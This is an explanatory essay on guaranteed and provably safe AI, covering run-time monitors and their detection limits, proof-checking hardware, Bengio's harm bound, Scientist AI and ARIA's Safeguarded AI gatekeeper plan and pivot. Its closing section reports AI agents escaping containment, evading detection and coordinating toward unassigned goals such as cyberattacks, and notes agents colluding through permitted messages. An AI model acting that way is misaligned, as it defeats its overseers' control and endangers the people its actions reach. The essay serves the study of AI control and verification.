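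Ammann replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model has to be accurate but doesn't have to be exact. A model that only requires a temperature to stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. It also doesn't need complete data about the starting state. For the vehicle, a lower limit on the braking rate is enough.

This answers the objection about precision but does not fully answer the one about truth, because someone still has to justify the lower limit, and a proof can do that only relative to another theory. For example, Ammann cites as a useful simplification the simulation in which Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot. It represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which is good enough for the robot to beat most people, but the approximation has no certified error bound.

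The two sides also disagreed about biology. Dickson thought that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a whole human body. Ammann proposed a narrower check of whether any protein from a virus could help it enter a human cell. This check would reject some useful gene therapies, and it would miss some harms other than infection. Steve Omohundro, in a comment on Ammann's essay, suggested having a biosafety board list the permitted sequences, so that the proof would only have to show that the synthesis machine makes nothing else. That claim is much easier to model, but the guarantee would then rely on the board to judge correctly which sequences are safe.

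Some critics attacked a stronger claim than the proposal makes. Martinez Suñe pointed out that Dalrymple and colleagues want a quantified limit on the probability of failure, not a failure rate of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI is dangerous because it can carry out complicated plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI might correct its mistakes as it goes and plan with a model that no person can audit, whereas a verifier needs a model that is right in advance.

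Ammann's reply did not persuade Hatfield-Dodds, who called the approach "vaporware" and complained that advocates limit it to well-understood domains when arguing that it is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI when arguing that it is important. Ammann had indeed written that the approach does not suit chatbots and fits problems like managing power grids better. Hatfield-Dodds also supported monitoring AI systems in use, but thought a real guarantee would make this pointless. That is true only if the guarantee is about the world itself. A proof shows what follows from the model's assumptions, and monitoring can reveal that an assumption has failed, so a developer needs both.

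Specialists in safety engineering are also sceptical. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call the proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative". They agree that testing alone cannot justify very high confidence, but prefer several layers of simpler safeguards around the AI. They also warn that accidents often happen because engineers draw the boundary of a system too narrowly, so every component works as specified but the combination still fails. A proof about a world model with the same boundary would not rule out such accidents.

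Since then, the British programme that funds much of this research has moved towards systems that are easier to model. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple proposed a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration, and attributed the change of plan to rapid AI progress, not to the criticism. It is easier to prove things about software because engineers design computers to follow exact rules. Ammann also suggests in a 2026 plan that for subjects such as climate and epidemics, verification may have to check for "consistency" instead of "correctness". Checking consistency would help find contradictions in a model, but would not show that its predictions are right.

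### Checking the model while the system runs

A *run-time monitor* compares observations with the world model while the system runs. ModelPlex, a method for building such monitors, automatically derives the checks from a verified model and proves them correct. As *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes, the monitor sits between the controller and the machinery. If an action does not fit the model, the monitor can replace it with a safe fallback. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) uses this method to stop a robot when its motion does not fit the model. Developers can also run the checks before deployment. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses them to find disagreements between a simulator and a formal model of self-driving cars.

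Suppose that in the vehicle's model the brakes always deliver a deceleration of at least 4.8 m/s², which is enough to stop before a wall 42 m ahead. A monitor reads the speed every 0.1 seconds and raises an alarm if it has fallen by less than 0.48 m/s. On a wet road it falls by only 0.25 m/s, so the alarm goes off at the first reading. By then the wall is 40 m away and the vehicle needs 78 m to stop. The alarm can't prevent the crash, because the fallback is to brake and the vehicle is already braking.

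The alarm comes too late because weak brakes have no visible effect until someone uses them. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) states the general limit that a monitor detects a violation through its physical effects, while the proof of recovery assumes that the fallback acts when the violation begins. The developer can gain time by testing the assumption earlier. If the vehicle taps its brakes for 0.1 seconds 100 m from the wall, the test reveals the problem with 98 m left, which is enough. This works only if the road near the wall is no more slippery than where the vehicle tested its brakes.

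Sensor errors delay detection further. If each speed reading can be off by 0.05 m/s, the measured change in speed can be off by 0.1 m/s. A monitor that never raises a false alarm is guaranteed to detect weak brakes within 0.1 seconds only if they slow the vehicle at less than 2.8 m/s². Over a full second, it is guaranteed to detect braking below 4.6 m/s², but the vehicle travels almost 18 m in that time. A stricter monitor would react sooner but would often stop a vehicle whose brakes are fine.

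Monitoring is also limited to what the sensors record. A monitor that checks whether an AI system's code passes its tests will not detect a hidden flaw that the tests do not trigger. If the sensors themselves rely on AI, as with a camera that has to recognise other vehicles, a recognition error can give false information to both the controller and the monitor. Even if every observation so far fits the model, the next one may not.

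A developer can prepare for this with a second, more cautious model. The vehicle might keep enough distance to stop with a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² until a brake test shows that the road is dry, and only then rely on 4.8 m/s². The safety proof then holds on wet roads too. It still fails on ice, unless the developer has also planned for ice and accepts keeping the vehicle 200 m from every wall.

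## Which proposals remain tractable, and what do they guarantee?

Every proposal for provably safe AI has to give up some usefulness, certainty or coverage of the real world. For example, a vehicle that stays 200 m from every wall is easy to prove safe, but it can't drive down most streets.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed in 2023 that hardware should run only software that comes with a proof of compliance. *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda by Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, sets requirements for a whole system, such as a vehicle, rather than for the neural network inside it. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio asks how to make an AI provably unlikely to take a harmful action. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes Scientist AI,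 a predictor without goals of its own that the non-profit LawZero is developing. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme appears twice in the table below because its aims have changed since 2024.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0, for no quantitative guarantee, to 10. Dalrymple's 2024 plan for Safeguarded AI explains several of the upper levels. Level 6 covers coherent but approximate estimates of risk. Level 7 adds a search for the worst choices that the model leaves open. Level 8 adds a practical limit on the error of the estimate, and Level 9 adds an upper bound on the risk that is certain to hold in the model. A proof that harm never occurs in the model gives an upper bound of zero, so it reaches at least Level 9.

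| Proposal | Models it needs | Compromise that makes it computable | Guarantee left | Verifier level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provably compliant hardware and software (Tegmark and Omohundro) | Digital programs and circuits, with a few physical assumptions | The hardware refuses code that has no proof | Code that runs obeys its formal rule, if the hardware works as modelled | At least 9 |
| Whole-system requirements and run-time assurance (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry) | Hybrid systems with learned components | Simulation looks for failures, and a verified backup takes over when needed | The system stays safe while the backup's assumptions hold | At least 9 for the backup, testing for the rest |
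| Harm bound over many world models (Bengio) | A list of models that includes the true one | The guardrail blocks an action if any plausible model finds it too risky | The risk stays below a limit, with a chosen confidence | 9 if computed exactly, 6 or 7 if approximated |
| Scientist AI (LawZero) | Probabilities for statements in ordinary language | Training approximates them, and dangerous predictors are assumed to be rare | Training is unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden harmful goals | About 6 |
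| Safeguarded AI, 2024 plan | Continuous, random and nondeterministic models with neural networks | Limited horizons, certificates and a backup controller | The probability of a specified harm stays below a limit in an audited model | 7 to 9 |
| Safeguarded AI since 2026 | Software and hardware first, physical systems later | AI writes proofs, and a small program checks them | The product has the proved property under stated assumptions | At least 9 for software proofs |

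### Hardware that demands a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro propose that software come with a proof that it obeys a formal contract. The hardware runs the software only if a small checker accepts the proof. A second contract governs who may change the first. They argue that this scheme would constrain even a far more intelligent AI, because no amount of intelligence lets an AI do what is mathematically impossible.

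Undecidability is no obstacle to this scheme, because the hardware can refuse any code that has no proof, even if the code is safe.

Such hardware could include a chip that works only in certain places. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. If the reply arrives within a millisecond, the chip is at most 150 km away, because light travels 300 km in that time. An attacker can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light. The proof needs to cover only a short program and one law of physics.

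The proof also assumes that nobody has copied the key, so Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that erases its secrets when someone tampers with it. Even then, the guarantee covers only the chip's location, so someone on another continent can still log in and use the chip to plan an attack.

A large neural network is not expected to come with a proof, so one proposal is that AI could extract the algorithms the network has learned and rewrite them as ordinary code, which is easier to verify. This may work for parts of a network that compute something simple. Nobody has done it for a whole frontier language model, so for now formal verification is tractable for the hardware and software around such a model but not for the model itself.

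### Requirements for the whole vehicle

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry start with a requirement such as "the vehicle never hits the wall" and derive what the camera's neural network must do to meet it. Suppose the vehicle approaches the wall from 100 m away at 20 m/s, and the network processes an image every 0.1 seconds, or every 2 m. The vehicle brakes as soon as the network detects the wall, and it can stop in time if it starts braking at 42 m. The network therefore has to detect the wall in only one of the 30 images taken between 100 m and 42 m. If it missed each image independently with a probability of 50%, it would miss all 30 about once in a billion approaches. But the misses might not be independent, since fog could obscure the wall in every image.

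A simulator can search for situations in which a network's mistakes make a vehicle crash. It first compares the vehicle's behavior when the network is always right with its behavior when the network is always wrong. If the vehicle stays safe in both runs, or crashes in both, the network's answers make no difference, so the search can concentrate on the other situations. The search may still miss a failure, so Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry also propose *run-time assurance*, which adds a monitor and a verified backup controller.

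The 2024 plan for Safeguarded AI includes a similar backup. Dalrymple notes that checks during operation are especially useful when checking every case beforehand would take exponential computation. The monitor only has to examine the present situation. Such a backup works well for a vehicle that can brake, but an AI that gives medical advice has no comparable option, since withholding advice can also harm the patient.

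### A bound from many world models

Bengio's harm bound addresses a different problem, uncertainty about which world model is right. The guardrail uses many models and blocks an action if the action's probability of harm is too high.

In a simple version, the developer lists possible models and gives each a starting probability. As observations arrive, the guardrail updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and drops a model only when its probability falls below 5% of its starting value. It allows an action only if the risk is acceptable under every remaining model.

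If the true model is on the list, the guardrail has at most a 5% chance of dropping it, however long the system runs. This is because 1 divided by the true model's current probability is a supermartingale, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value.

In the wet-road example from the discussion of chance, the starting probability of a wet road is 1% and the sensor is right 90% of the time. The guardrail drops the wet-road model when its probability falls below 0.05%. That takes two "dry" readings, so the vehicle must still allow 80 m for stopping after the first and may rely on 40 m after the second. If the road is wet, the chance that "dry" readings ever get two ahead of "wet" ones is 1 in 81, or about 1.2%, well below the guaranteed limit of 5%.

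For a short list this takes almost no computation. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a draft on the forum LessWrong, identifies two assumptions as topics for further work: *realizability*, which means that the true model is on the list, and *countability*, which means that the models can be numbered. If the braking rate can be any real number, each exact value may have probability zero, and the argument above no longer works. The developer can round the rates, but then the true rate may be missing from the list.

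A longer list makes realizability more plausible but the calculation harder. In the extreme case, the list contains all computable worlds, and no algorithm can compute the probabilities exactly. If a neural network estimates them instead, the 5% limit no longer follows unless someone can bound the network's error.

### A predictor without goals

Scientist AI is an attempt to approximate such probabilities for almost any statement in ordinary language. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes two main design choices. First, the training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Second, training never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone receives its answers.

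A separate guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the *log-odds* of a specified harm by at least a set amount, α. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Doubling a small risk, for example from 1% to 2%, raises its log-odds by about 0.7.

The main theorem of Bengio and colleagues limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the log-odds of the harm too much even behind the guardrail:

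probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their distance from the ideal probabilities. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase a group's share of dangerous predictors. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

The proof is a short calculation with averages, so the strength of the result depends on C and R. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that C is small because nothing in training favours those answers. Both arguments are plausible but hard to test. A large network with random settings almost never predicts well, so one can't sample random networks to estimate what share of the accurate ones are dangerous. The formal requirement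 that training not depend on consequences is also, in the paper's words, "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior".

Even if C and R are tiny, the theorem gives the odds for a training run and does not verify the predictor that the run produces. It also measures danger by the ideal probabilities *given the data*, not by what happens in the world. If the data contain nothing about ice, a predictor that assigns skidding a very low probability can count as safe.

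A perfectly honest predictor also needs what the paper calls guardrail adequacy, which means that the answers the guardrail releases must not add up to a large risk. Suppose α is 0.01 and each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds by 0.009. If these effects add up, the log-odds rise by 9, which multiplies a very small risk by about 8,000.

LawZero wants to use the predictor to screen the actions of other AI systems. The theorem does not yet support this use against a hostile AI, because it does not cover queries designed to mislead the predictor. It also leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and agents built on the predictor. Work on such agents is under way, and Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to Scientist AI in September 2026, according to LawZero (2026).

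### The gatekeeper plan of 2024

Safeguarded AI was the most direct attempt to build a world model, specification and verifier together. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gave it £59 million. Dalrymple's plan centred on a *gatekeeper*, an AI that would keep another AI within agreed limits. Existing frontier models would help experts write a world model and a specification, search for proofs, and train a controller that was easy to verify.

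A typical guarantee would have the form "if condition A holds at time t₀, the probability of B at time t₁ lies in this range". Limiting the time horizon avoids some undecidable questions about unlimited time. The plan originally required sound bounds, but a revision also accepted estimates that become correct only in the limit, provided the method searches for worst cases. That lowered the minimum from Level 9 to Level 7, making the plan more tractable but the guarantee weaker.

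The choice of applications mattered as much as the mathematics. Dalrymple looked for problems that scientists already understood in principle, that were not too sensitive to their starting conditions, and that were hard mainly because they had many interacting parts. Examples included balancing an electricity grid and running clinical trials. These criteria exclude many of the systems where computability or missing knowledge would be the main obstacle.

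The plan's larger aim was to change how governments and companies develop AI. According to the plan, they might agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees if this took less than 15 years and provided more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI during that time.

### Why ARIA changed course

By April 2025, nine teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA also invited bids, due by 1 October 2025, for a single £18 million grant to develop the machine learning, but cancelled the competition in November.

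Dalrymple told ARIA that the last four or five frontier models had exceeded expectations. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable, because many of the abilities it was supposed to develop would probably appear in ordinary frontier models. Even before the cancellation, Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win the grant.

The £18 million went to tools for modelling and proof, and the programme turned to making society more resilient to AI. The May 2026 plan by Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives two reasons for the new direction, neither of which has to do with undecidability. AI had progressed faster than expected, and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

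ARIA also dropped the planned second phase for physical applications such as grids. The original idea was to offer a safer way to use powerful AI than an open chat interface. According to ARIA's programme page, this depended on high-risk AI not becoming openly available, a possibility that rapid progress had ruled out. The first phase continued to its planned end, and the programme now funds eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones.

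The new targets are easier to verify, but the guarantee has a different purpose. The 2024 plan was meant to limit the harm an AI system could do through its own actions. A proof about phone software protects the phone against certain attacks, whether by an AI or a person, but doesn't limit what the attacker can do elsewhere.

### State spaces without a limit

The tools are meant to be much more general than the first applications. Both plans aim for a modelling language whose state spaces need only be *σ-compact*, meaning each is a union of compact pieces that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In ordinary space with finitely many dimensions, "compact" means closed and bounded. The real line is σ-compact because it is the union of the closed intervals from −1 to 1, −2 to 2, −3 to 3 and so on.

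The condition therefore allows unbounded spaces, where the main theorems about robust safety do not apply. A verifier can still use the pieces by treating leaving a piece as a violation and running the grid search on more and more pieces in parallel. If the system is robustly safe and robustly stays inside one of the pieces, the search will eventually prove the system safe, provided an algorithm can build the grids. This works for a vehicle that stops before a wall. It fails for a server that counts its requests, because the count eventually leaves every piece, although a proof by induction may still succeed.

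The aim is reasonable for a modelling language, as it is for a programming language. But a developer who wants an automatic answer will have to use a smaller class of models, and one who uses the full language will depend on finding a certificate.

### Narrow and open-ended targets

A grid controller lies somewhere between a chip and an agent. Suppose a grid runs at 50 Hz and must stay above 49.5 Hz. Its spinning generators store 150 gigawatt-seconds of energy. If a power station that supplies 1.5 GW fails, the frequency starts to fall at

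50 × 1.5 / (2 × 150) = 0.25 Hz per second.

If batteries wait one second and then replace the lost power steadily over the next second, the frequency stops falling at about 49.6 Hz. If two such stations fail at once and the batteries replace all 3 GW just as quickly, it stops at about 49.25 Hz, which violates the specification. Both proofs are simple. Their value depends on whether the developer has listed the right failures, and engineers have long experience of how grids fail.

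Stabilising the climate is harder for a different reason, which is that the model itself is uncertain. In a simple model, the warming T follows CT′ = F − λT, where C is the planet's heat capacity, F is the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, and λ is how much more heat the planet sheds per degree of warming. If F is constant, T approaches F/λ, which a verifier can prove in a few lines. But if F is 3.7 watts per square metre and scientists know only that λ is between 0.9 and 1.5, the eventual warming is between about 2.5 and 4.1 degrees. Giving the verifier more computing power does not narrow this range. In reality, F also changes with what people burn and build, so a guarantee about the climate would need a model of politics and the economy.

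The same difficulty is worse for an agent that acts among people. A developer can prove that a software container stops the agent from opening certain files or spending more than £100. But the container does not control what people do after reading the agent's emails, and any useful guarantee about their actions depends on the developer's guess about how they will react.

### Are narrow guarantees enough?

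The best argument for narrow guarantees is that a dangerous AI has to act through computers, networks, laboratories and power supplies. If these resist attack, it matters less whether anyone can verify the AI itself. This protection also works against AI systems whose developers have verified nothing, which is important now that powerful AI is widely available.

HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, provides some practical evidence for this. Its verified components, such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system), withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Ammann notes that the systems tested included a helicopter with people on board. A proof can exclude a whole class of flaws, including ones that ordinary testing may miss and an attacker could exploit. The effort of writing proofs used to limit this method to small programs, but AI is now removing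 much of that limit.

The best argument against the narrow proposals is that an AI can do great harm without breaking any verified rule. A verified lock opens for anyone with the right key, including an AI that has persuaded the owner to hand over the key. A chip whose location is checked can still be used to train a dangerous model in a permitted country. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes incidents in 2026 in which AI agents escaped containment, tried to evade detection and coordinated towards goals that nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks. Much of the concern about advanced AI is about such open-ended behaviour, and the narrow proposals have no specification for it.

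These incidents support both arguments. A verified container could prevent an escape that exploits a software flaw, and verified infrastructure could make some of the cyberattacks fail. Even these narrow guarantees would be a substantial benefit. But agents can also coordinate through messages they are allowed to send. To block such messages, a guardrail needs a definition of the harm it should predict, and Bengio and colleagues leave that definition to the designers.
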